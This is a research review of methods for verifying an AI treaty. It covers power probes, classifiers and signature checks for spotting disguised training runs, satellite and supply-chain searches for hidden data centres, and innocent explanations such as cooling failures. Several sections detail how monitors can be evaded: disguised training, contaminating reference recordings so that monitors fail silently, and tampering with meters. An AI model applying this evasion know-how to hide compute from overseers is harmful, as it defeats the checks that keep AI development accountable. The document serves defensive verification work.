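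The verifier's own probe avoids this problem and can also detect activity that the built-in readings miss. Rahman and Tajdari put a plug-in power meter on a desktop machine for 49 of their runs. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the machine drew 68–80 watts more than the accelerator's built-in reading. During some of the disguised runs, the difference was 180–230 watts.

Gargiulo and Kulp placed a Rogowski coil around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. The coil is a flexible loop that picks up the changing magnetic field of the current in the cable. They took 10 million readings a second in five-second recordings. The H200 ran inference and three types of training with each of 17 open language models, as well as 25 tasks unrelated to AI. They recorded each of these workloads ten times, for a total of 930 ordinary recordings.

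Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not learned from. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 55%. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the accelerator changes the model's parameters at the end of each training step. The current briefly dips during the update, probably because the update is limited by how fast data can move through memory. A reading taken once a second could miss the dip, but accuracy was still 95% with only one in every 256 readings, so the probe does not need to be extremely fast.

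Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. They tested the classifier on each kind after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the disguised training in three of the four cases and between 48% and 88% in the hardest case, which an extra rule that checks for the dip raised to 98–100%. They set the rule's threshold so that it would add no false positives among the ordinary recordings, so that result is not evidence that it would add none elsewhere. In the four language models for which they published slowdowns, the disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, which makes a run between 1.4 and 3.3 times as long.

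The inference in these recordings also covers only the part of a chatbot's work that draws more power, since the models processed prompts but never generated answers.

Both classifiers did worst against disguises that were not in their training data. This is a serious weakness for treaty verification, because the verifier cannot know what disguises a state has developed in secret.

### Checking against a recording of declared work

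A signature check compares accelerators' activity with recordings of permitted work, so the verifier does not need to anticipate how other work might be disguised. Scher and Thiergart proposed it in their 2024 survey as a way to make simple measurements, such as power draw, harder to evade. The operator first runs its usual, permitted workloads while an inspector with temporary access to the code confirms that nothing else is running. The inspector records the accelerators' power draw or other activity as a reference. The verifier then checks new readings against this reference and does not need to see the code. If the readings depart from it, or the operator introduces a new kind of workload, the inspector looks at the code again.

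A signature check is much harder to evade than a classifier, because a hidden training run has to look like one of the operator's declared workloads rather than just unlike training.

Inspectors may also learn less from the check than they would from permanent access to the code. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to produce much the same signal whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity, so an inspector could watch it process harmless questions and never see the sensitive ones. Temporary access could still expose valuable secrets, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limited contact with their own country.

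Baker and colleagues suggest making the reference recordings on the verifier's own hardware instead. The recordings would then have to match the behaviour of a different set of chips, and a hidden flaw in the verifier's chips could compromise them.

### Kimpson's test

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) appears to report the first test of a signature check with a probe outside the chip. Kimpson clamped a Rogowski coil to the supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs, at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was writing answers, reading prompts and sitting idle. The other runs were ordinary training, training disguised in five ways, and work unrelated to AI. All the AI work used one small model with 168 million parameters.

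The software divides the current into five-second windows and describes each with 25 statistics that ignore its overall level. An isolation forest, which is a set of 500 trees, then scores the windows. Each tree repeatedly divides the reference windows at random values of random statistics. A window unlike the others usually ends up on its own after a few divisions, which gives it a high score. The forest is trained only on declared work, so a high score means that a window differs from the declared work.

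A separate set of recordings, also of declared work, determines how high a score must be before the software flags a window:

$$\tau = Q_{0.95}\{\,s(x) : x \text{ in the threshold recordings}\,\}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score of window $x$, and $Q_{0.95}$ is the value that 95% of the scores fall below. The threshold, $\tau$, was 0.629. The reference consists of the fitting recordings, from which the forest learns what declared work looks like, and the threshold recordings, which are used to set $\tau$.

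When the software monitors continuously, it starts a new window every second and raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows are above the threshold. The alarm ends after five consecutive windows are below the threshold.

Kimpson set aside one day's recordings to test the monitor. They contained 192 episodes of training, between 5 seconds and 4 minutes long, hidden within declared inference. He excluded four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor detected all the other 188. The median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. The monitor also detected all 188 under alarm rules ranging from two windows in three to five in five.

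The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under each of the five disguises. This is well above what the classifiers achieved in their hardest cases, but Kimpson's recordings do not include the disguise that worked best against both classifiers. He also did not adapt his disguises to the detector, whereas Rahman and Tajdari did. Scher and Thiergart had in mind a much harder test, a well-resourced state that can run any code it likes.

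The monitor raised one false alarm in about 8.8 hours of declared work, during the 8.35 hours when the accelerator was idle. The accelerator spent only 28 minutes generating answers and no time processing prompts. The monitor raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but so short a test can't rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour. The result mainly shows that the monitor rarely raises false alarms when the accelerator is idle.

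Kimpson also examined how stable and distinctive the signatures are, which Scher and Thiergart had left open. The signature of answer-writing changed little over five days, and the check flagged only 5 of 850 windows, each at the start of a run. In a rougher test that used references made from about four minutes of one day's work, the check wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so the verifier should record references over several sessions.

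Declared and hidden work had similar scores. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and windows of training or non-AI work between 0.66 and 0.71. In the hidden run that most resembled declared work, the lowest score was 0.658. Kimpson estimated that a different sample from the same threshold recordings could have put the threshold as high as 0.641, only 0.017 below that score.

### Loud and silent failures

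A signature check depends on its reference, so Kimpson tested it with references that were wrong in several ways. Some errors caused what he calls a loud failure, in which the monitor raises alarms about permitted work. Others caused a silent failure, in which it misses hidden training and raises no alarms about declared work. A broken probe can also stop a monitor from raising alarms, but the equipment worked normally in these tests.

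When the reference contained only answer-writing and left out idling, which was also declared, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the accelerator sat idle. Inspectors could make this mistake honestly by recording the busy periods and forgetting the quiet ones. The monitor would be useless until they corrected the reference, but the near-constant alarm would make it obvious that something was wrong.

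A smaller mistake was much more dangerous. Kimpson kept only answer-writing in the fitting recordings but included idle time in the threshold recordings. The forest had not been fitted on an idle accelerator, so it gave those windows high scores. The threshold is set to let 95% of the threshold recordings pass, so it rose from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes. It raised no alarms about declared work, and its record on the test day's answer-writing was identical to the working monitor's.

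Training in the reference recordings also caused silent failures. If an operator trains while the inspector is recording, the monitor will later accept some of that training as normal. When training made up about 5% of the threshold recordings, detection of the best-hidden run fell to zero. A 7% share of the fitting recordings was enough to hide one common type of training completely, though the monitor still caught another type every time. Declared work did not set off more alarms than before in either case. The inspector must therefore be certain that no training takes place during the recording, but Scher and Thiergart admit that it could be difficult to confirm that the code on display is the code running.

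This makes an absence of alerts hard to interpret, because the operator may be complying or the monitor may have failed unnoticed. The verifier can check the monitor by running a known test workload, which Kimpson calls a positive control. He used ordinary, undisguised training on the same accelerator. The working monitor flagged 100% of it, while the monitor with the idle-time mistake flagged 0.17%, so one test would have exposed the fault.

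The same control did not expose the contaminated threshold. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training but missed every window of the best-hidden run. Ordinary training scores well above declared work, so it still exceeds a slightly raised threshold. A useful control has to resemble declared work as closely as the training the verifier is trying to find.

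This reduces the signature check's advantage. The verifier does not need examples of disguised training to build the monitor, but does need good ones to test it. A monitor that passed all its tests might still miss training that a state has disguised better than any of the verifier's examples.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from a signature check means that the accelerator did something the operator had not declared, which may not have been training. When Kimpson ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, such as large matrix multiplications, the monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time, although no training took place.

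Hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work all scored within the same narrow range, so a higher score is not stronger evidence of training. The check also flagged every window of a run that performed all the calculations of training but discarded each update, so the model never changed.

The alarm is still useful if the treaty requires operators to declare everything they run. Undeclared work would then break the declaration rule, whatever the work was, and the operator would have to explain it. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change its work. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors examine the relevant code to decide whether a violation has occurred or the reference needs updating. They leave open how much access inspectors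 should then have and how often they could request it.

### Comparing the methods

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software learns from | Examples of training and other work | Examples of training and other work | Declared work only |
| Source of readings | Operator's machine, once a second | External probe, 10 million a second | External probe, 200,000 a second |
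| Hardware | Nine accelerator models, at most eight accelerators together | One H200 | One H200 |
| Main result on ordinary work | 98.2% correct, 3.06% false positives | 97% correct | False positives: 0.6% when writing answers, 0.1% when idle |
| Detection of the hardest disguises | 43% for the hardest kind | 48–88%, or 98–100% with an extra rule | At least 99.9%, without the hardest disguise from the other studies |
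| Meaning of an alarm | Probable training | Probable training | Undeclared work |

The studies used different workloads and disguises, so their percentages can't be used to rank the methods. Kimpson made a more direct comparison by training a classifier on his own recordings, including those of the declared work. The classifier did almost as well as the signature check. It found all 188 hidden episodes, and it detected 76% of windows against the disguise it handled worst. It raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of answer-writing, while the signature check raised none.

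Classifiers that had not learned from the declared work gave unpredictable results. Kimpson rebuilt two from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. One detected all three runs in which training and inference shared the accelerator, but labelled every window of prompt-reading as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prompt-reading but completely missed the best-hidden run. These results may be somewhat unfair to Gargiulo and Kulp's method, because Kimpson used different equipment and his version reached 91% accuracy on their recordings instead of 97%. Still, a verifier could not have known in advance which result to expect.

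Knowing the operator's normal work therefore seems to matter more than choosing between a classifier and a signature check. A verifier could use both on the same probe, using the signature check to detect undeclared work and the classifier to help judge whether that work was training.

### From one accelerator to a data centre

None of the three studies comes close to the scale of a real site. Kimpson measured a single accelerator, as did Gargiulo and Kulp, and neither study tested whether one probe could monitor several at once. Large training runs use thousands of accelerators in many machines, and the models they train are thousands of times larger than Kimpson's.

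Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might need one sensor for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Measuring each chip separately could also require redesigning servers to fit a device between the chip and its power supply. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

The example site would need 70,000 probes. If every accelerator produced false alarms at the rate Kimpson measured during idle time, one every 8.35 hours, the site would produce about 8,400 an hour. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when hundreds of accelerators trigger them together, since a large run uses many accelerators at the same time. But a routine software update could also change the current in hundreds of accelerators at once.

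Fewer probes might be enough if the verifier placed them at random. If 700 accelerators were diverted, 300 randomly placed probes would have a 95% chance of covering at least one of them. But the operator must not know which accelerators have probes, and a coil around a power cable would be hard to hide from the staff who work beside it.

Every new kind of workload would also need a new reference recording and another period of access to the code. Kimpson's declared work came from one model, whereas a commercial operator may serve many models under constantly changing demand and replace them often. Kimpson did not test how quickly the need for recordings and access would grow. Traffic entering and leaving a cluster could provide a separate check for undeclared work, the approach taken in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026).

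States may also refuse to let a verifier's equipment so close to their chips. Kimpson and colleagues expect that realistic agreements will rarely allow such detailed access, which is one reason they developed a method that uses measurements of the site's main supply. Verifiers might have to rely on metering that supply at most sites and probe individual processors only at sites that have already raised suspicion.

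## Finding undeclared data centres from outside

Meters and probes can only monitor sites that the verifier knows about, so a state that meant to break the treaty might train AI models in an undeclared data centre. The Scher draft's registration rule would make such a site illegal whatever it was used for, but someone would still have to find it.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list five national technical means of finding undeclared data centres in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They call these a valuable starting point that could plausibly reveal large AI infrastructure, but expect them to struggle against a concerted effort to hide it. They don't specify what size counts as "large", and the smallest site a verifier could find differs a lot between methods.

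### Satellite images

A large AI data centre is recognisable from above mainly by its cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that maps these sites, lists three features in its *Methodology* that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans, on the roof or beside the walls; rows of backup generators; and an electrical substation.

The cooling units also give a rough measure of size, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that has to leave the building. Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of the computing equipment as

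$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n\,c}{k}$$

where $n$ is the number of cooling units, $c$ is the capacity of each, and $k$ allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates $c$ from the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The building's permit implied about 212.

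Most estimates are less accurate. When Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, such as one based on a chip count, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned its model on the same reference data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the computing equipment at the example site draws 70 megawatts, an estimate would usually fall between 50 and 98 megawatts. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

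Measuring a known site is much easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch AI usually starts from company announcements, news reports or existing databases. For example, it learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, searched satellite images of the county for cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Inspectors looking for a secret site would have no such lead. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. The gap is partly due to its focus on the largest sites and on the United States. Some buildings are also hard to assess from above, such as Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

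The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is also doubtful about searching without a lead. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even sites of 50–100 megawatts or more may look too generic to identify. It considers satellite images much more useful for following construction. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. Most data centres take 18–30 months to complete, so a verifier would have many chances to notice a new one, but it would have no such chance with a site finished before the treaty began.

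Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Their evidence is a single classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site could fit into 2,000 square metres but would need cooling equipment that normally serves far larger buildings. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as their neighbours. The times in this table use the same assumptions as the earlier table for the example site.

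| Hidden site | Power draw | Cooling visible from above | Ordinary buildings with similar cooling | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Conventional data centres, much larger commercial buildings | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 12 days | 32 years |
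| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 4 months | 320 years |

A single site too small for satellites to find hardly matters if the treaty bans runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, but if the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a building that could pass for a supermarket from above could finish a prohibited run in under two weeks.

These limits also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that a verifier could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Nobody seems to have published the chance of finding a hidden site of a given size within a year, which is the figure a verifier would most want.

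### Heat

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because heat from computing hardware is hard to hide. There is little evidence yet of how well this works. FAS expects HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, to show useful detail at its 3.5-metre resolution, but leaves testing this to future research. One study of satellite data from 2004 to 2024 reported that land at data-centre sites became about 2°C warmer when the sites began operating. Masley, who reviewed its method, disputes that the effect is real. Even a reliable temperature reading would not identify a data centre, since smelters also give off a lot of heat.

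Infrared would probably be least useful at sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, drawing 150–200 megawatts. At the 35-metre depth of existing underwater sites, they expect natural temperature variation to mask the warming at the surface in most open coastal waters. Underwater microphones might detect the transformers' hum from 5–20 kilometres away, but ships, wind farms and offshore platforms produce sound at the same frequencies.

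Construction would be easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20–30 of them can install the power cables such a site needs. Repairs might also reveal the site. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, was unexpectedly interrupted about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would be more likely to choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Seismic and acoustic sensors could help confirm an underground site, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but only if the verifier already knew roughly where to put them.

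### Electricity supply

Utility records can show a large load even if the building looks ordinary. Analysts would look for high consumption that barely changes between day and night. A 10-megawatt load is easy to see in the records, but many other customers have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which is most likely an undercount. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, the largest drawing up to 500 megawatts. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. A 0.1-megawatt data centre is one of millions of similar commercial customers in the United States alone.

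The verifier also needs the utility's records, which it can get through the utility's cooperation or, as Wasil and colleagues note, espionage. They expected that the verifier could estimate a site's computation reasonably well from its energy use, at least for large violations. This looks optimistic given the later finding that the energy used per operation varies 25-fold on a single A100.

A site with its own power plant might not appear in grid records, but gas turbines are visible from above, and their number gives some idea of the site's capacity. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis showed 35 turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. These photographs came from an aeroplane, and a state can close its airspace, but FAS thinks satellite images could also have revealed the turbines. Scher and Thiergart point out that some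 naval reactors already produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to generate that much covertly. They estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts.

### Chips, customs and money

A verifier can count chips instead of searching for buildings. It adds up the chips made by the few manufacturers, subtracts those that states have declared or destroyed, and looks for the rest. In principle this method works for data centres of any size, because even one missing chip leaves a gap in the accounts. But a gap does not show where the chips are, or whether they are all in one place.

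The accounts are far from complete. In the estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten use, analysts had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million untraced, enough for 14 sites like the example site. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

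Customs records could show a surge in AI hardware imports that a country's declared sites do not explain, and banks could report unusual purchases of such hardware. Smuggling weakens both methods. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite US export controls. A surge can also have an innocent cause. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service.

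*Introducing Plan A*, an essay on a proposed agreement between the United States and China, is more optimistic about tracing chips. It reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips by searching for giant data centres and checking the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. The remaining 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips would still be about 300,000. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations. Each side could check those declarations against manufacturers' records, but less reliably for chips that had changed hands several times.

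### Whistleblowers and dispersed sites

A whistleblower can report a site of any size and may also know what it computes, which the other methods cannot show. Wasil and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers legal protection, anonymous reporting channels and payment. They cite an American programme that gives people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the resulting penalties, under which three whistleblowers at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. A verifier would have to check such a report, since an employee might be mistaken, hold a grudge or want the money.

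If $n$ people know about a site and each independently has a probability $p$ of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 1%, for illustration, that chance would be 18% for 20 people, 63% for 100 and over 99.9% for 1,000. A state that watches its employees closely could push $p$ towards zero for all of them at once. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that staff do not have to make contact themselves.

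The number of people involved is central to an argument by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the Scher draft. An evader might train one model over the internet on thousands of clusters, each below the draft's registration threshold of 16 H100s. The draft forbids this, but the owner of any one cluster could deny taking part. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the paper's simulations, which extrapolate to scales nobody has tried, this rule nearly doubles the evader's costs and forces it to use five times as many sites.

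MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and thinks it is impossible to guarantee that nobody would report it. The argument depends on states locating nearly all chips when the agreement starts, and on technicians being able to contact someone outside safely. It also depends on challenge inspections, since inspectors at one site might find evidence linking it to the others.

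A state may not need so many sites, though. If it can hide buildings of 10,000 H100s, as Koopmanschap and Barten think possible, ten would hold 100,000. The state would then have to keep ten groups of staff quiet instead of securing tens of thousands of locations. MIRI's argument is therefore much more convincing for a company or a smuggling network than for a government with secure sites and loyal personnel. The unaccounted-for chips also make the argument's first assumption doubtful, at least until states have searched thoroughly.

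### From a location to a request for access

Combining several kinds of evidence can narrow the search. A building with well-hidden cooling may still draw an unusual amount of power, and a site with its own generators may still need visible cooling. Suppose satellite images show an unregistered building with a new substation and enough cooling for 70 megawatts of equipment. The verifier knows where the building is and roughly how much power it can use, but not whether it contains AI accelerators, conventional cloud servers or machines that can only mine cryptocurrency.

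The rhythm of a training run's power use might help identify it, but the verifier has no meter on the building's supply, and utility readings are usually far too infrequent to show the pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the traffic between accelerators during training stays on the site's internal network. The little traffic that leaves the building is easy to disguise or stop. If the owner says the building is a cryptocurrency mine, the verifier will usually have to ask for access to check.

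## Cooling failure, faulty sensors and other innocent explanations

Owners of suspected buildings, and operators of declared sites that the verifier already meters, will usually have an innocent explanation, and often it will be true. Suppose the meter on the example site's main supply raises an alert, and the operator says that a cooling pump has failed. A failed pump can easily trigger a level alarm, which goes off when the site's total power leaves the range that the declared work should produce. But it is a poor explanation for a cadence alarm, which goes off when the tracker detects a cycle that repeats about once a second.

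### Sensor faults

The verifier should probably suspect its own equipment first, since faulty equipment is the easiest explanation to check. A meter that has drifted out of calibration makes every reading wrong by the same small percentage. On a 100-megawatt supply, a 1% error is one megawatt, about as much as a training run on 700 accelerators draws. Drift alone could therefore trigger a level alarm or prevent one.

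It cannot trigger the cadence alarm. If the meter multiplies every reading by $g$, the strength of every fluctuation changes by a factor of $g^2$, and so does the median that the tracker compares it with:

$$\ln(g^2 S_{k,j}) - \ln(g^2 \tilde{S}_j) = \ln S_{k,j} - \ln \tilde{S}_j$$

The contrast stays the same, and so does the score.

A small clock error does the tracker little harm either. If the meter's clock runs 1% fast, a line at 1 Hz appears at 0.99 Hz, a shift much smaller than one of the tracker's frequency steps. But a cheap clock can drift by a minute in a month, which could make a drop in power seem to come before the pump failure it followed. An honest operator's account would then look false.

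Random noise is more likely to hide a spectral line than to create one. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the meter's noise was also about 10,000 times weaker than the fluctuations from inference at the relevant frequencies.

Probes around the cables of single accelerators are more delicate. A Rogowski coil that has come loose may read too low and pick up current from neighbouring cables. Kimpson's signature check does not depend on the overall level of the current, so a low reading alone would not matter, but interference would make up more of the signal. Even without a fault, his check flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. He also warns that a different digitiser, the device that turns the probe's signal into numbers, could change how idle windows score. A verifier that replaces a broken digitiser with another model may therefore have to record its reference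 again.

Lost data can look like a training run if the software handles it badly. Suppose a faulty link drops one reading every second and the software records each missing value as zero. The power then seems to dip once a second, a frequency in the middle of the tracker's range. The verifier can avoid this by marking missing readings as missing and excluding any five-minute window with too many of them.

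Telling a fault from tampering is harder, because both can produce the same readings. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter would show signs of tampering and that the operator cannot forge its noise. In practice, the verifier would want seals, a spare meter on the same cable and a known test load to check both meters. If the two meters disagree, at least one is wrong. A change that appears on both is probably real, unless something affected both meters.

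A single accident can disrupt both a site and its monitoring, so a meter that fails just when the site behaves oddly is weaker evidence of tampering than it seems. When a data centre in Microsoft's West US region lost power on 7 February 2026, customers of one of Microsoft's monitoring services had incomplete data for more than 20 hours, according to the company's *Azure status history* (2026).

The verifier may also want to use the operator's own sensors, for example to check whether the cooling water really got hot. Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* points out that such sensors have no authentication, so staff cannot be sure that a temperature reading came from the sensor. A high water temperature in the operator's records is therefore only slightly better evidence than the operator's word.

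### What happens when cooling fails

Cooling failures are common enough that an operator could plausibly claim one. The Uptime Institute found in its 2026 analysis that cooling caused 14% of outages with a significant impact, second only to power, according to DCNN's *Extreme weather prompts revision of cooling strategies*.

How fast the chips heat up depends on which part of the cooling system has failed. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) treats a liquid-cooled server with eight accelerators as a single warm object, whose temperature $T$ follows from the balance of heat:

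$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - \frac{T - T_{\text{room}}}{R} - \gamma\,\dot{m}\,(T - T_{\text{in}})$$

$P$ is the heat from the chips, and $C$ is the heat needed to warm the server by one degree, which the paper puts at 12,000 joules. The second term on the right is the heat that escapes through the casing, whose thermal resistance $R$ is 0.08°C per watt. The last term is the heat the coolant carries away. The coolant arrives at a temperature $T_{\text{in}}$ of 27°C and flows at a rate $\dot{m}$, and $\gamma$ converts that flow into cooling.

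If a pump stops, the last term disappears. Eight one-kilowatt accelerators then heat the server by about 0.67°C per second, and heat escaping through the casing slows this by less than a tenth. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) gives 50–72°C as the usual range for air-cooled accelerators and reports that one older Nvidia chip, the V100, starts to throttle, or slow itself down, at about 85°C. Chips starting in that range would reach 85°C in roughly 20 seconds to a minute. *ETCInfer* (2026), an inference scheduler, uses a similar heat balance to estimate how long an accelerator has before it throttles.

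The operator has much more time if a chiller fails, because the pumps still circulate cold water. A thousand tonnes of water could absorb 70 megawatts for ten minutes while warming by 10°C. If some of the chillers keep working, the halls may take hours to overheat.

That happened at a Microsoft data centre in Sydney on 30 August 2023. Brent Ozar's *Production DBA* (2023) gives a timeline of the failure. The last column of this table is inferred from the events, not measured.

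| Time (UTC) | Event | Likely effect on power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 08:41 | Voltage sags on the utility's line | Brief dip |
| 08:43 | Five chillers fail to restart | Falls by what the chillers were using |
| 10:30 | Monitors report failures in storage and databases | Falls gradually as hot equipment shuts itself down |
| 11:15 | Repeated attempts to restart the chillers have failed | Continues to fall |
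| 11:34 | Staff decide to shut down two data halls | Falls sharply |
| 20:29 | All but two database nodes are working again | Mostly recovered |

The halls needed at least four chillers and had seven, five running and two on standby, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*. The five running chillers stopped and did not signal their pumps to start, and by the time staff tried to restart the chillers by hand, the water was too hot to put through them. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reported that staff had to turn off the servers to let the water cool.

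An even slower failure halted trading at CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, in November 2025. CME's systems run in CyrusOne's data centre in Aurora, Illinois. According to a confidential report described by Carrier Management (2025), staff there didn't follow the protocol when they prepared the cooling towers for cold weather on 26 November, and the cooling system later became overloaded. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reported that CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 a.m. on 27 November, about 12 hours before the outage. The first repairs made matters worse, and several chillers failed. The temperature passed 100°F (38°C), according to Particle.news' *CyrusOne Adds Backup Cooling After CME Trading Outage*. Markets stayed closed for more than ten hours, although the building never lost power, according to Bloomberg's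 *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025).

A verifier would want evidence like the 4:19 a.m. warning. CyrusOne sent it long before anyone asked for an explanation, and its clients have their own copies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, left similar records when a data centre in Virginia overheated on 7 May 2026. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the status updates, and the second, 28 minutes after the first, mentions rising temperatures. EcomCrew's *AWS Outage Knocks Out Coinbase, FanDuel After Virginia Data Center Overheats* reports that normal cooling returned more than 20 hours after the incident began. A government data centre with no outside customers would not leave records like these.

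An honest operator may also be unable to explain a failure at first. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, a fault in one backup battery unit led every chiller and water pump to shut down. The laboratory's presentation, Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), still listed the reason as an open question. After storms disrupted the chillers at a data centre in Phoenix in 2026, Botcrawl's *RadiusDC Phoenix Outage Caused by Major Cooling Failure* noted that no complete technical explanation was public. An incomplete account in the first few days is therefore weak evidence of deception.

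### Which alarms a cooling failure can set off

A cooling failure could easily set off a level alarm. The site uses less power when chillers stop, and still less when accelerators slow down or shut off. Server fans may run faster and raise the total for a while. When cooling returns, the servers restart in stages and power use climbs back over several hours.

An overheated accelerator might also set off a signature check, because it runs its declared work at a lower clock speed and its current could then differ from the reference. Kimpson tested training with a reduced power limit but did not test declared work under the same conditions, so nobody knows how many false alarms a hot day would cause.

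A cooling failure should not set off the cadence alarm, because the tracker's normalisation keeps slow changes in power from looking like a line. A sudden drop in power spreads across many frequencies, but it affects only about two of the 36 frames. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a cooling failure, so a verifier should test this before relying on it.

Throttling is the one part of a cooling failure that might produce a faster rhythm. An accelerator can change its clock speed in about 50 milliseconds, according to *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters*, so a single hot chip could slow down, cool slightly and speed up again every few seconds. But thousands of chips would have to do this in step to produce a line at the site's main supply, and heat alone would not synchronize them.

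Throttling does not prove that the cooling has failed, either. *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers* (2026) examined records from a computing cluster at MIT and found sudden power drops of more than 15%, which it attributes to throttling. The drops were associated with long periods of heavy use, and the chips never reached the manufacturer's limits of 80–90°C. Training is one of the heaviest uses, so throttling at a site with normal water temperatures might be weak evidence against the operator.

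### Harmless loads that keep time

Some permitted work has a rhythm of its own, and for a cadence alarm this is a much better explanation than a failed pump. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model:

- a full training calculation that throws away its result;
- a calculation of gradients alone;
- a repeating piece of scientific code;
- a processor's power-control loop;
- a generator that sends inference requests at regular intervals.

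Three classifiers scored these, one of them combining eight features of the power readings. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly, but they also labelled each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of recordings.

A better classifier would not solve this problem, because any detector that has only the power readings must treat two loads alike if they draw power in the same way. Taking readings more often would not help distinguish training from the calculation that throws away its result, because that calculation performs every step of training, including the update. The simulated loads had strong cycles, though. The request generator, for instance, moved the inference load up and down by 50%, and traffic at a real site might vary far less regularly.

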